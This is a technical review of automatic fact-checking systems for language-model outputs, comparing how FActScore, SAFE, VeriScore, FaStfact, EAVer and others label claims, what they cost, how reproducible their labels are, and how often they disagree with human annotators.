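SAFE, a checker that searches Google, tests each claim for relevance before looking anything up. The test is meant to remove claims such as a mention of the Nile in an answer about the Eiffel Tower. Song and colleagues ran it on five texts with 211 claims, and it removed 11% of them. Of the removed items, 42% were tautologies or not claims at all, but the other 58% were relevant claims. One was the construction date of an Italian castle, in an answer to a question about beautiful castles. The 58% is rough because it represents only about 13 claims, but it shows that the filter can discard the kind of claim a fact-checker handles best.

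VeriScore filters out unverifiable claims as it splits the text, extracting only claims about an event or a state. In GPT-4's answers, it found about two verifiable claims per sentence in biographies and 0.03 in short stories, which is roughly what one would hope for. Three annotators preferred its claims to SAFE's 93% of the time, but they were choosing the list with less unverifiable content, which favors a strict filter. In Metropolitansky and Larson's comparison, VeriScore missed nearly half of the verifiable content.

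The remaining claims could have one of three labels. VeriScore divides a claim into parts and defines the labels by what the search results contain for each part:

- Supported: every part has a result that supports it and none that contradicts it.
- Contradicted: some part has a result that contradicts it and none that supports it.
- Inconclusive: some part has neither kind of result, or has both.

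These definitions overlap. Suppose a model writes that Curie won her second Nobel Prize in 1912 and celebrated in Warsaw, and the search results give the year as 1911 but don't mention a celebration. The claim fits the definitions of both "contradicted" and "inconclusive". The prompt in *ElementCheck* (2026) has the same problem. Its label "not enough evidence" also covers missing and conflicting evidence, so a reader can't tell an obscure claim from a disputed one.

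In practice, Song and colleagues merged VeriScore's "contradicted" and "inconclusive" labels into "unsupported" because contradictions were rare. When people labelled 320 claims, they found 55% supported, 2.8% contradicted and 42.2% inconclusive. The merged group held 144 claims, and the evidence contradicted nine of them.

VERIFY, the checker in *FactBench*, puts claims it cannot settle in a separate "undecidable" category, but these claims still affect how models rank. Llama 3.1 405B had a smaller share of unsupported claims than the 70B version, yet it scored slightly lower on the hardest prompts (68.6% against 70.1%) because undecidable claims earned no credit. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues attribute this to the larger model's adjectives. It called a Debian handbook "a solid foundation" for learning the basics, which VERIFY found undecidable. The smaller model called the same book a guidebook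 to the basics, which VERIFY marked as supported, so the difference in tone affected the factuality score.

Elsewhere in the same work, undecidable claims count as half an error. To select difficult prompts, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues computed

H = (unsupported + 0.5 × undecidable) / √(verifiable claims),

choosing the weight of 0.5 because about half of the undecidable claims in their sample were factual. That is sensible for an average over many claims, but it doesn't give any single claim a usable label. Another checker, Factcheck-GPT, avoids the problem by relying on the language model's own knowledge when a search finds nothing. It agreed with human labels more often than VERIFY did, but its labels then rest partly on a model's memory, and so do the confidence scores they are supposed to grade.

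All of these filters have to judge a claim before anyone has looked for evidence. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, gave a language model statements from 14 fact-checking datasets, without the accompanying documents, and discarded the ones it found ambiguous or unverifiable, about 42% of the total. One example is "This is not considered overpopulation," where nothing identifies "this." The sentence can be checked in its original context, but that context was lost when the sentence was extracted, so a filter of this kind removes badly rewritten facts along with opinions.

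### Ten claims, two winners

The choice of policy can decide which uncertainty method wins. Take ten claims, of which six are supported (s), two contradicted (d) and two unverifiable (u). Two methods rank them from most to least confident:

- Method A: s s s s u s u s d d
- Method B: s s s s d s s d u u

If unverifiable claims count as wrong, the six correct and four incorrect claims form 24 correct-incorrect pairs. Method A ranks its first unverifiable claim above two supported ones and its second above one, so it orders 21 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.875. Method B ranks one contradicted claim above two supported ones and makes no other errors, so it orders 22 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.917.

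Dropping the unverifiable claims leaves 12 pairs. Method A now has all of them in order and scores 1.0, while Method B still has two out of order and scores 0.833. The PR-AUC ranking also reverses, with Method A rising from 0.85 to 1.0 and Method B falling from 0.92 to 0.75.

Each of the two unverifiable claims may be true or false, though the evidence doesn't settle which. The table adds the remaining possibilities. If one claim is true and the other false, the score depends on which one is true.

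| The two unverifiable claims | AUROC of A | AUROC of B |
|---|---|---|
| both count as wrong | 0.875 | 0.917 |
| dropped | 1.000 | 0.833 |
| one correct, one wrong | 0.857 or 0.952 | 0.762 or 0.810 |
| both count as correct | 1.000 | 0.625 |

Method B scores better than Method A only if both unsettled claims are false. If 43% of unsettled claims are false, as estimated from the hand check in *FactBench*, and the two claims are independent, the probability that both are false is about 18%. A two-way label nevertheless counts both as false by default. Method B leads under that label because it gives low confidence to claims that the source doesn't cover, but it is worse than Method A at telling supported claims from contradicted ones.

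If 20% of claims are unverifiable, dropping them instead of counting them as false can raise the share of correct claims from 60% to 75%. A method with an average confidence of 0.60 may then look underconfident rather than well calibrated. Dropping these claims also leaves out the obscure subjects on which readers most need a warning. A benchmark that keeps all three labels and publishes scores under both policies would at least let readers see whether the best-scoring method depends on the policy.

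### True but undocumented

Suppose a model has read about Hibo Wardere's memoir in its training data and gives the correct title with high confidence. The confidence is justified, but it counts as an error if the claim is checked against Wikipedia and Wikipedia doesn't support it. This complicates Fadeeva and colleagues' argument for uncertainty scores. One of their complaints about ordinary fact-checkers is that the knowledge sources are incomplete, and a method that looks only at the model could fill the gaps. Grading the method against such a source penalizes it for being confident in true claims that the source doesn't cover.

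One could reply that a reader who can't confirm a claim shouldn't rely on it, so a low score is the right advice. There is something to this, but the score would then measure a different quantity. If no false claim finds support,

P(supported) = P(true) × P(documented, given that it is true).

A model's claim about a little-known person might have a 90% chance of being true, while the source covers only 60% of the true facts about such people. The chance that the source supports the claim is then 54% (0.9 × 0.6). A method that reports 90% confidence looks overconfident when scored against support labels, but 54% understates the chance that the claim is true. Tuning confidences on support labels pushes them towards the lower number, including for obscure facts that the model reliably gets right.

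If confidence means the probability of being correct, it should depend on the model's grounds for the claim, not on how thoroughly Wikipedia covers the topic. A guessed book title should get a low score even if the guess is right. A tool can show separately whether it found a source, which is also useful to know. Vague praise has no probability of being true, and a score of 0.5 would treat it as a factual claim with even odds, so it is better to leave it unscored.

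## How automatic fact-checkers label claims

Automatic fact-checkers differ in where they look for evidence, how much text the judging model sees, and what it does when there is little evidence. We can compare the main systems by following one claim, "She won a Nobel Prize in 1912," which a splitter might extract from the earlier sentence about Marie Curie. That sentence gives the wrong year for her second prize, which she won in 1911.

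### One Wikipedia page

FActScore, published by Min and colleagues in 2023, set the pattern for later fact-checkers. It uses InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, to break each sentence of a biography into facts. For each fact, a retrieval program searches only the Wikipedia page of the biography's subject and picks the five passages that best match the fact. The page comes from a copy of English Wikipedia dated 1 April 2023 and is cut into passages of up to 256 tokens. Replacing the retrieval program with a plain keyword search changed the results by less than a point.

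The judging model then receives the five passages, the fact and the question "True or False?" When ChatGPT is the judge, its written answer determines the label. Min and colleagues also used a small LLaMA model whose word probabilities are available, and in that case the label depends on whether "True" or "False" is more probable. The vague "She" in the Curie claim isn't a problem here, because every passage comes from Curie's page. One of them very likely gives the year as 1911, so the label should be "not supported."

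This design depends on knowing in advance which page to search. When Fatahi Bayat and colleagues ran FActScore on answers to everyday questions, no single page fitted, so they matched each claim to the five closest Wikipedia topics.

### Searching the web

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, checks claims against Google search results instead of a Wikipedia page. A search query needs a name instead of "she", so a model first rewrites the claim as "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1912." A second call tests whether the claim is relevant to the question. The model then makes five searches, using the results so far to write each new query, and a final call gives the verdict. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, count up to 13 calls for one claim: two for rewriting and relevance, five to write queries, five to Google and one for the verdict.

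Repeated searching helps most when the first query fails. For the Curie claim, the first search would almost certainly return the right year and the other four would add nothing. A later system called FIRE stops searching as soon as it can settle the claim. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, it made 38 searches per response, compared with 107 for SAFE.

VeriScore splits text into claims and rewrites them in a single step. The model receives one marked sentence, up to three sentences before it, one after it and the original question, and writes out only the verifiable claims, replacing pronouns with names. VeriScore then searches Google using each claim as the query. The judging model receives the title, link and snippet (the line or two of text under a search result) for up to ten results. Human annotators found the first result informative for 36% of claims and the last for only 13%, so a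 longer list would probably add little.

Song and colleagues used GPT-4 to extract claims and found that GPT-4o's verdicts best matched people's. They also trained a small open model for each task on the larger models' output, so that other researchers could run VeriScore without paying OpenAI.

VERIFY, the checker behind *FactBench*, uses the open model Llama 3 70B for every step. It works from the whole response instead of a few neighbouring sentences, sorts the pieces into types such as facts, instructions and questions, and rewrites the checkable ones so that they stand alone. Its search resembles SAFE's, with five rounds in which the model assesses the latest snippets before refining the query. The main difference is in the final step, where the model summarises the relevant evidence, works out how it bears on the claim, and can answer "undecidable", while SAFE has only two labels. VERIFY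 would label the Curie claim "unsupported" because the evidence gives a different year.

### Fewer calls

All these systems get slower as the number of claims grows. *VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical VeriScore run on a response of 14 sentences and 23 claims. The run takes about 100 seconds and requires 14 calls to extract the claims, 23 searches and 23 verdicts.

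Their replacement, VeriFastScore, extracts and labels claims in one model call. Before extracting any claims, it searches Google with each full sentence of the response, collects ten results per sentence and puts all the snippets into one prompt with the response. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, then lists the claims with a label beside each. For the Curie sentence, one search has to cover her birthplace, her profession and both prizes. GPT-4o did this combined task poorly when given only a few examples, so Rajendhran and colleagues trained the small model on thousands of responses that VeriScore had labelled. VeriFastScore is 6.6 times faster than VeriScore, but it learned VeriScore's mistakes along with its correct labels.

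Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FaStfact*, skip the search for claims that look easy. Their system takes in several sentences at a time, or the entire response, and the model that extracts the claims also judges them from memory. It can choose a definite label (supported, non-supported or irrelevant) or a hedged one (likely supported, likely non-supported or unsure). FaStfact accepts the label without searching if it is definite and if

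C = P(y | x)

exceeds a set threshold, where x is the claim and y the label. C is the probability that the model gives to the label's token. Most current models know when Curie won her prizes, so the claim would probably become "non-supported" without any search.

FaStfact checks the remaining claims more thoroughly than VeriScore does. It searches Google with each claim and downloads the full pages, which average 7,054 words, compared with 24 for a snippet. A keyword search finds the relevant parts, and the judging model labels the claim "supported," "refuted," "conflicting evidence," "not enough evidence" or "unverifiable." FaStfact leaves "unverifiable" claims out of the count, in case the extraction step missed an opinion.

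Wan and colleagues compare the two kinds of evidence on the claim that the global smartphone market grew 27% annually from 2010 to 2015. VeriScore's ten snippets contained growth figures for single years and quarters but nothing for the whole period, and the label was "not enough evidence." FaStfact found a page with yearly sales, which rose from 297 million phones in 2010 to 1,424 million in 2015, and labelled the claim "refuted," as the human annotators had. That verdict was right, because sales grew by an average of about 37% a year. The judging model's reasoning was poor, though, because it relied on growth having varied from 59% to 14% a year, and "27% annually" normally means an average.

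### Agents

In the newest checkers, the model decides what to search for and when to stop. EAVer, which Zheng and colleagues published in September 2026, is a single trained model that runs the whole process. It lists the claims, gives each a confidence of high, medium or low, and groups claims about the same subject. If every claim in a group has high confidence, the model labels the group from memory. Otherwise it searches for the whole group, writes a short note on the results and uses the note to label each claim. The four Curie claims would need at most two searches in total.

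To train it, Zheng and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the correct labels for a set of texts, and Claude wrote 1,447 example runs, including real searches. Small models such as Qwen3-8B then learned to imitate the runs without seeing the correct labels.

Other agents put more effort into checking. The checker in *DeepFact* (2026), which verifies claims in long research reports, reads the whole report for context, plans several different Google queries and summarises the documents it finds. It then looks in each document for details that the summary left out, and repeats the cycle until it has enough evidence or runs out of budget. *Generating Biomedical Fact-Checking Reports with RL-Enhanced Agentic Search* (2026) describes an agent that searches PubMed, a database of medical research, and reads only titles and abstracts because the full papers are long and often unavailable. It produces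 a report with separate sections for supporting and refuting evidence.

The older systems are now used mostly as baselines. *ElementCheck* (August 2026) still included SAFE, VeriScore and FaStfact among its baselines. Recent benchmarks are more likely to label claims by combining Google search with full web pages, as *DailyReport* (2026) does. Research on uncertainty has been slower to change, and several of its best-known results rely on FActScore labels.

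### What the labels cost

The table shows each procedure applied to the same text of 14 sentences and 23 claims. For SAFE, we assume that every claim passes the relevance test. For FaStfact, we assume that the model reads the response in one piece and labels two thirds of the claims from memory, which is typical of the tests by Wan and colleagues. For EAVer, the table instead gives the measured average over two benchmarks.

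| Checker | Evidence | Searches | Model calls | Judging model | Final labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 5 passages from one Wikipedia page per claim | none on the web | 37 | ChatGPT or a small LLaMA | supported, not supported |
| SAFE | Google results from 5 queries per claim | 115 | 198 | any prompted model | supported, not supported |
| VeriScore | up to 10 Google snippets per claim | 23 | 37 | GPT-4o or a trained Llama 3 8B | supported, unsupported |
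| VERIFY | Google snippets from 5 rounds per claim | 115 | several per claim | Llama 3 70B | supported, unsupported, undecidable |
| VeriFastScore | 10 Google results per sentence | 14 | 1 | trained Llama 3.1 8B | supported, unsupported |
| FaStfact | memory, then full web pages | 8 | 9 | any prompted model | supported, non-supported, irrelevant |
| EAVer | memory, then shared search results | about 3 | one running dialogue | trained Qwen3-8B | supported, unsupported |

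Song and colleagues paid $1,038 to run the GPT version of VeriScore on 400 GPT-4o responses, or about $2.60 each, while Min and colleagues paid human annotators $4 per biography. The VeriScore responses were much longer, averaging about 40 sentences compared with six to ten for the biographies, so the cost per sentence was about 6 cents for VeriScore and 40 to 65 cents for the annotators. The GPT-4o labels that Shelmanov and colleagues used cost only about 3 cents per biography prompt.

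Wan and colleagues ran several checkers with the same underlying model and counted the tokens each used. SAFE used 49,622 per response, VeriScore 22,848 and FaStfact 5,615. FaStfact's token use varies with the text, though. When they later used it to rank models, it averaged 19,571 tokens on GPT-4o's responses and 29,980 on DeepSeek-R1's.

These differences determine what a benchmark's designers can afford. At $2.60 a response, 500 responses from each of five models would cost $6,500. The newest systems save much of this money by searching less and relying more on the judging model, but that creates another problem for this kind of grading.

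### A fixed copy or the live web

A fixed copy of Wikipedia gives the checker the same evidence for a claim on every run. Wikipedia is also fairly consistent internally. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, lists among the method's assumptions that the source doesn't contradict itself, but Wikipedia occasionally does. For example, Min and colleagues found that the page on the Australian politician Tim Fischer gave two different years for the start of his term as ambassador to the Holy See.

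The main drawback of the 2023 copy of Wikipedia is that it is out of date. If a 2026 model correctly writes that an actor won an award in 2025, the copy can't support the claim, and FActScore will count it as an error. A newer copy would solve this but would also change the labels of older texts, so new results wouldn't be comparable with published ones unless someone relabelled the older texts.

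The web covers recent events and obscure people much better, but anyone can publish on it. The page that settled the smartphone claim, for example, contradicts itself. Its table lists 1.34 billion smartphones sold in 2023, but elsewhere it says manufacturers shipped 43 billion that year, about 32 times as many. If a model repeated the second figure, a checker that retrieved only that passage would find support for it.

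The checker in *DailyReport* treats the web pages that an answer cites as key sources for judging that answer. This is a sensible way to test whether a search agent reports its sources faithfully. But if the agent copied a false statement from a page it cites, the checker may count that page as evidence for the statement.

### Labels from the judge's memory

A judging model can still rely on its prior knowledge when it is given evidence. One false claim in the FActScore data is that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian. The LLaMA judge answered "True" even when given Wikipedia passages, which Min and colleagues attribute to the association between his name and Nigeria. They added a second test, which hides each token of the claim in turn and measures how well it can be predicted from Wikipedia text. This test used a passage calling Oboh a Canadian architect and rejected the claim. When the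 tests are combined, a claim counts as supported only if it passes both.

Factcheck-GPT's fallback on memory may explain another wrong label. In an example from Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, Llama 3.1 405B described LLaMA, which is a family of models, as a tool for testing other companies' models, including those of Google and Microsoft. VERIFY labelled the claim unsupported, while Factcheck-GPT labelled it supported. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues ran Factcheck-GPT with a version of GPT-3.5 whose training data ended in 2021, before LLaMA existed, so its memory could not have contained the answer. VERIFY used a newer model as its judge, so the comparison isn't quite fair to Factcheck-GPT's design.

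FaStfact and EAVer first try to label each claim from the checking model's memory, before looking anything up. When Wan and colleagues used FaStfact on responses from 13 models, it labeled between 58% and 78% of each model's claims from memory alone. This may be a good trade-off for measuring how factual a model is, because most of those claims are easy.

Using FaStfact's C to decide a claim's label is harder to defend when the labels are used to grade uncertainty methods. C is a model's confidence in its own verdict on a claim, and one of the main families of uncertainty methods produces almost the same number by asking a model whether a claim is true. A benchmark labelled this way partly measures how well one model's confidence agrees with another's. The problem is worst when the same model, or a closely related one, writes the text, scores it and labels it.

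A researcher can turn off EAVer's confidence rule with only a modest increase in searches. When Zheng and colleagues did this on one benchmark, the number of searches rose from 4.1 to 7.7 per response, still less than half of what VeriScore needed in their main comparison, and accuracy changed little. The judging model could still favour its own beliefs when it reads the evidence, as in the Oboh case, but every label would have some evidence that a person could inspect.

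### Getting the same label a year later

Each new model's text needs fresh labels, so a comparison between an old model and a new one is fair only if the checker labels claims the same way both times.

One obstacle to reproducing a checker's labels is that the models it uses change. In January 2024, OpenAI shut down the InstructGPT model that FActScore used to split text into claims, so nobody can repeat the original procedure exactly. Researchers usually substitute a newer model and keep the checker's old name. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues ran SAFE with GPT-3.5 in 2024, and Zheng and colleagues ran it with GPT-4.1 in 2026. These two versions could easily label the same claim differently. Checkers built on downloadable models, such as VERIFY and VeriFastScore, avoid this problem as long as researchers keep a copy of the exact version.

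Search results are harder to preserve because Google changes its index and ranking, and pages change or disappear. Zheng and colleagues trained EAVer with a fixed local collection of documents because results from outside search services fluctuate, but they switched to Google for the final tests.

Rajendhran and colleagues searched for the same content in two ways, once with separate claims and once with the full sentences. The results give some indication of how much the evidence depends on the search query. Only 17% of the web addresses from the claim searches also appeared in the sentence searches, and for about 40% of claims the two searches had no address in common. Different pages can contain the same facts, so the evidence overlapped more than the addresses did.

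The labels changed less often than the addresses, but they still changed often. With sentence searches, VeriFastScore gave the same label as VeriScore for 66% of VeriScore's claims, gave a different label for 18%, and left out another 15%. These differences come from changes in both the model and the evidence. The two systems' scores for whole responses still had a correlation of 0.80, because many of the differences cancel out in an average. They don't cancel out in the same way for AUROC, which depends on each claim's label.

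Saving the evidence solves part of the problem. If a benchmark stores the snippets or pages next to each claim, and not just the label, another researcher can run a new judging model on the same evidence and see which labels change because of the judge rather than because the web has changed. For new texts, the closest thing to a repeatable checker would use a stored collection of documents and downloadable models for splitting text into claims and judging them. FActScore with a LLaMA judge comes close, but its stored collection ends in April 2023.

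## How often the labels are wrong

Storing the evidence makes a label repeatable, but the label can still be wrong. To measure how often a fact-checker errs, researchers have people label the same claims and count the disagreements. In the audits below, checkers and people disagreed on 7% to 30% of claims. The rate depends on the checker, the text, and the evidence the people consulted.

### A good average can hide bad labels

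Min and colleagues validated FActScore with freelancers hired through Upwork, who labelled the facts in three systems' biographies of 183 people. Two freelancers labelled the same tenth of the data and agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts, depending on which system wrote the biography. Several automatic versions of FActScore then labelled the same biographies, and the table gives the percentage of facts that each version marked as supported.

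| Labels from | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| ChatGPT judge | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |
| LLaMA judge | 56.6 | 75.4 | 71.6 |
| LLaMA judge plus hidden-token test | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
| Coin flips | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

Min and colleagues report an error below 2% for FActScore. This error is the difference between the judge's average score and the freelancers' average score, and it stays below 2% only if the researcher picks the right version of the judge for each system. The LLaMA judge with the hidden-token test is within 1.4 points of the freelancers' average for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, but 9.9 points too low for PerplexityAI.

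A checker's average can also match the true average when many of its labels are wrong. Suppose a source supports 60 of 100 claims, and a checker rejects 12 of those and accepts 12 of the other 40. Its average is 60%, which is correct, but 24 of its labels are wrong. On text from InstructGPT and ChatGPT, labeling each fact by coin flip would have given a score closer to the human one than the plain LLaMA judge did.

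Min and colleagues found that the ChatGPT judge labelled individual facts more accurately than the LLaMA judge with the extra test, but most of its mistakes were accepting facts that Wikipedia didn't support. The LLaMA judge made more mistakes, but they largely cancelled out. The ChatGPT judge is the better choice for grading confidence scores, though the LLaMA judge might be a reasonable choice for ranking models by accuracy. Fadeeva and colleagues checked FActScore's labels one at a time and found 77.2% of them correct.

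### Audits of individual claims

Wei and colleagues first validated SAFE by comparing its labels with the existing Upwork labels on about 16,000 facts, and the two matched for 72%. They then re-examined 100 of the disagreements using the whole web and judged SAFE correct in 76. Taken at face value, these results imply that SAFE was wrong on about 7% of all the facts (24% of the 28% where the labels disagreed), plus any that both sides got wrong. But the freelancers had used only Wikipedia, so many of the 76 cases may reflect a difference in evidence rather than careless labelling.

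A later test was less favourable to SAFE. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had three university students label 786 facts from 18 biographies. The students could search the internet, and their majority vote decided each label. SAFE's labels matched the majority's on 84% of the facts, FActScore's on 70%, and those of the team's own checker, BAFE, on 89%. BAFE first compares a fact with a Wikipedia page, much as FActScore does, and runs a single Google search if the page doesn't support the fact.

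FActScore seems to err mostly by rejecting facts that are supported. It disagreed with the students on 236 facts, and BAFE disagreed with them on 84. BAFE's second step, a Google search, can only change a label from "not supported" to "supported." If BAFE's first step produces the same labels as FActScore, at least 152 of the 236 disagreements must be facts that FActScore rejected and the students accepted. Zhao and colleagues likewise blame FActScore's low agreement mainly on its limited evidence.

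Wan and colleagues built a larger set, FaStfact-Bench, from 400 responses by four models. Ten annotators corrected the claims that FaStfact had extracted, then corrected its labels. They agreed with FaStfact on whether a claim was supported for 93% of claims, and on the exact label, such as "refuted" or "not enough evidence," for 85%. These figures are probably too high, because the annotators started from FaStfact's output and could leave a label as it was when they were unsure. When annotators relabelled a tenth of the set, they agreed with each other 95% of the time, but that figure may be too high for the same reason.

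Agreement on whether a claim was supported was lowest for biographies, at 87.5%, and highest for HelloBench, a set of long essays and advice, at 96%. But HelloBench is an easier test. People marked 89% of its claims as supported, so a checker that accepted every claim would have agreed with them 89% of the time. They marked only about half of the claims in biographies as supported.

FaStfact's errors also mostly cancelled out across datasets. Its overall factuality score, which accounts for accuracy and the number of claims, was 0.780, compared with 0.792 from the human labels. But the score was 0.155 too high for biographies and 0.115 too low for HelloBench.

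Rajendhran and colleagues ran a smaller check of VeriFastScore, in which the first author alone reviewed 401 claims from 21 responses and found about 8.5% of the labels wrong. Of the wrong labels, 76% marked a claim as supported when the evidence didn't support it. About 10% of the extracted claims were too vague to verify, usually because the response left out a name or date.

The most recent audit, in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), checked VeriScore on a sample of 300 claims. Two of the paper's co-authors labelled the claims without seeing VeriScore's labels. They agreed on 203 claims, and VeriScore's labels matched theirs on 84% of those.

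| Checker | Claims compared | Who labelled them | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 786 | three students | 70% |
| SAFE | 786 | three students | 84% |
| BAFE | 786 | three students | 89% |
| FaStfact | about 6,900 | ten annotators, starting from its output | 93% |
| VeriFastScore | 401 | one co-author | 91.5% |
| VeriScore | 203 | two co-authors who agreed | 84% |

The percentages aren't directly comparable. The students searched for evidence themselves, so a checker lost points whenever it failed to find a relevant page. In the audits of VeriFastScore and VeriScore, people judged each claim only against retrieved evidence, so those audits count misread evidence as an error but not evidence that the search never found. Both checkers would probably do worse if measured against the truth.

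### Which way the errors go

VeriScore was much more reliable when it accepted a claim than when it rejected one. Among the claims on which the annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of its acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. Biographies by Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in the study, had on average 12.0 accepted and 15.6 rejected claims. At those rates, the search results would support five or six of the rejected claims in an average biography and fail to support fewer than one of the accepted claims. These estimates are rough because Amatya and colleagues balanced their sample across labels and the rates exclude claims on which the annotators disagreed.

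VeriFastScore had the opposite tendency, although it was trained on VeriScore's labels. Its prompt contains about 186 evidence snippets for the whole response, compared with at most ten for each VeriScore verdict. This may be one reason for the difference, since a snippet about something else can look like support for a claim.

*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested five language models as judges, giving them each claim and the document to check it against, so they did no searching. On 9 of 14 datasets, the judges recognised unsupported claims less reliably than supported ones, by more than 10 percentage points. This suggests that a judge with the right document tends to accept too many claims. A checker that has to find its own documents also rejects true claims when its search fails, as FActScore often did. VeriScore doesn't fit this pattern, since it rejected many claims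 that people found to be supported by the search results.

### Why checkers get claims wrong

The checker often isn't given the passage it needs. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty mentions that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. The film's Wikipedia page confirms this, but FActScore checks the claim only against Flaherty's page and rejects it.

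A web search can also miss well-documented facts. SAFE rejected the true claim that the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla appeared in numerous plays, although his Wikipedia page describes his stage career over several paragraphs. SAFE received only short search snippets, which described him as an actor and theatre director and listed some of his films and television programmes. Google had also added notes such as "Missing: career plays" to some snippets. These notes mean only that a page lacks some of the search terms, but a judging model can mistake them for evidence about the actor, so BAFE deletes them before judging.

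In other cases the judge has relevant evidence but misreads it. One biography correctly said that the film *City of God* had four Academy Award nominations. SAFE's searches kept returning the same snippet, which began "75 wins & 50 nominations. Academy Awards, USA." The 50 nominations cover awards of every kind, but SAFE counted them all as Academy Award nominations and rejected the claim. BAFE ran one search, kept the page titles, and found a Wikipedia snippet with the right number. Repeating a search doesn't always improve the evidence, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that the duplicates distracted the judge.

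A claim's wording can also mislead a judge. Godbole and Jia measured how many of a claim's two-word sequences also appeared in the document. In summaries and long answers, the judges caught only about half of the unsupported claims that copied most of their wording from the document. The false Curie claim is of this kind, because "won a Nobel Prize in 1912" differs from an accurate sentence by a single digit. The judges also rejected many supported claims that heavily paraphrased the document.

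Rajendhran and colleagues found that VeriFastScore's false acceptances often came from evidence that only partly matched the claim or that described a similar entity in a different time or place.

Checking some claims requires facts from several parts of a document. To test this, Godbole and Jia ran one judge on long documents twice, first whole and then in 500-token chunks, with a separate verdict for each chunk. For claims whose wording was spread across chunks, splitting changed more than 10% of the labels from supported to unsupported on 8 of 11 datasets. Changes in the other direction stayed below 5%. FActScore can combine passages from one page but not from different pages.

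A judge may also rely on its memory over the passage, as the LLaMA judge did when it described Samuel Oboh as Nigerian. It is unclear how common each of these causes is, because the audits mostly give examples rather than counts. Most of the judging models date from 2023 to 2025, and current models probably misread passages less often, but they still can't use a passage that the search didn't find.

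### How far to trust the human labels

All these error rates are calculated as if the human labels were correct. The two annotators in the VeriScore audit agreed on 78% of claims. Given the proportions of each label, they would have agreed on about 56% by chance, so Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.50. VeriScore agreed with one annotator on 80% of claims and with the other on 75%, about as often as they agreed with each other. The 84% in the table is higher because it covers only the claims on which the annotators agreed. Both annotators also judged that 24 of the 300 items were not claims.

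The students in the BAFE study were more consistent, with all three agreeing on 685 of the 786 facts. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 50 of the disagreements and attributed only 24% to annotation mistakes. Most of the rest came from different readings of the claim or different standards of strictness. One disputed claim was that *City of Men* is a TV series, which is true, but a film has the same title. Another was that Ramesses III "established the stability of Egypt." Some students accepted it because he defended Egypt against external threats, while others thought defending a country is different from making it stable.

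Ten of the 30 unsupported PerplexityAI claims that Min and colleagues examined were not straightforward factual errors:

- Five were subjective, such as praise for Chadwick Boseman that PerplexityAI had copied from a journalist's quotation on Wikipedia.
- Three were annotation errors. One annotator rejected the claim that Zamfir Arbore worked for the newspaper *Românul*, which the newspaper's page confirms and Arbore's own page omits.
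- One was irrelevant to the person.
- One repeated a mistake in Wikipedia, which credited a film with several awards in one place and a single award in another.

The annotation errors resemble FActScore's mistake about Taylor Hackford, because people who check only one page miss what is on another. If the annotators and the checker both look only at the subject's page, they can agree on a wrong label, and that label will be counted as a success in the agreement rate.

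Seo and colleagues looked for mistakes in human labels on a larger scale. They began with 1,749 claims from 14 fact-checking benchmarks, each paired with a document, and had four large language models judge them. When a model's verdict differed from the human label, three further model-based judges assessed its reasoning. The reasoning passed all three judges for 344 claims. Two co-authors then examined each of these, spending about four minutes per claim.

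| Finding | Claims | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|
| The human label was wrong | 117 | 6.7% |
| The claim was ambiguous | 159 | 9.1% |
| The model was wrong | 68 | 3.9% |

The models were right in 63% of these disputes, excluding the ambiguous claims. The shares of mislabelled and ambiguous claims are minimums, since nobody re-examined the claims where all four models agreed with the human label. However, the examiners read the model's reasoning before deciding, so a persuasive argument may have swayed them in some close cases.

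After the human labels were corrected and ambiguous claims removed, the number of unsupported claims in these benchmarks fell from 869 to 693, while the number of supported claims rose from 872 to 897. Human labels of "unsupported" were therefore less reliable than labels of "supported," as with VeriScore.

The two examiners agreed on only 52.4% of the disputed claims in the first round because so many were ambiguous. They reviewed many of the others again to rule out simple slips. The most frequent problem, in 38% of the ambiguous claims, was incomplete or indirect information in the document. In 30% the problem was vague or ambiguous language, and in 20% it was a need for outside knowledge. For example, if a document about football says "United" and the claim says "Red Devils," a reader who doesn't know that both are names for Manchester United may reject the claim. In another 10%, the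 answer depended on rounding, such as whether 1,000.3 supports a claim of 1,000.

Cleaning the labels also changed the checkers' ranking. MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, originally ranked second of nine, with a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels) of 73.4 against 72.7 for OpenAI's o1. With the cleaned labels, MiniCheck ranked fifth, with 81.2 against o1's 85.4.

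Part of this change may come from how Seo and colleagues selected the claims. They removed an ambiguous claim only if a large general-purpose model had disagreed with its label. A similar model such as o1 probably disagreed with many of the same labels, so removing those claims would help it more than MiniCheck. The team left the four models used for this selection out of the ranking, which reduces this bias but doesn't eliminate it.

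### Equal accuracy, different labels

Two checkers can have similar accuracy and still reject different claims. Godbole and Jia found that GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a small specialised model, had almost the same average balanced accuracy, at 76.2% and 77.4%. On 5 of the 14 datasets, they agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them rejected. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialists' questions, GPT-4 Turbo correctly classified 68% of the supported claims and 53% of the unsupported ones, while the smaller model's rates were nearly the reverse.

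These differences affect the error rates that the checkers report for other systems. On summaries of broadcast interviews, all five checkers had a balanced accuracy between 68% and 72%, but three underestimated the error rate of every system that wrote the summaries, while the other two overestimated it. The same checkers consistently overestimated error rates on another dataset, RAGTruth. A researcher therefore can't assume that a checker's bias on one dataset will be the same on another.

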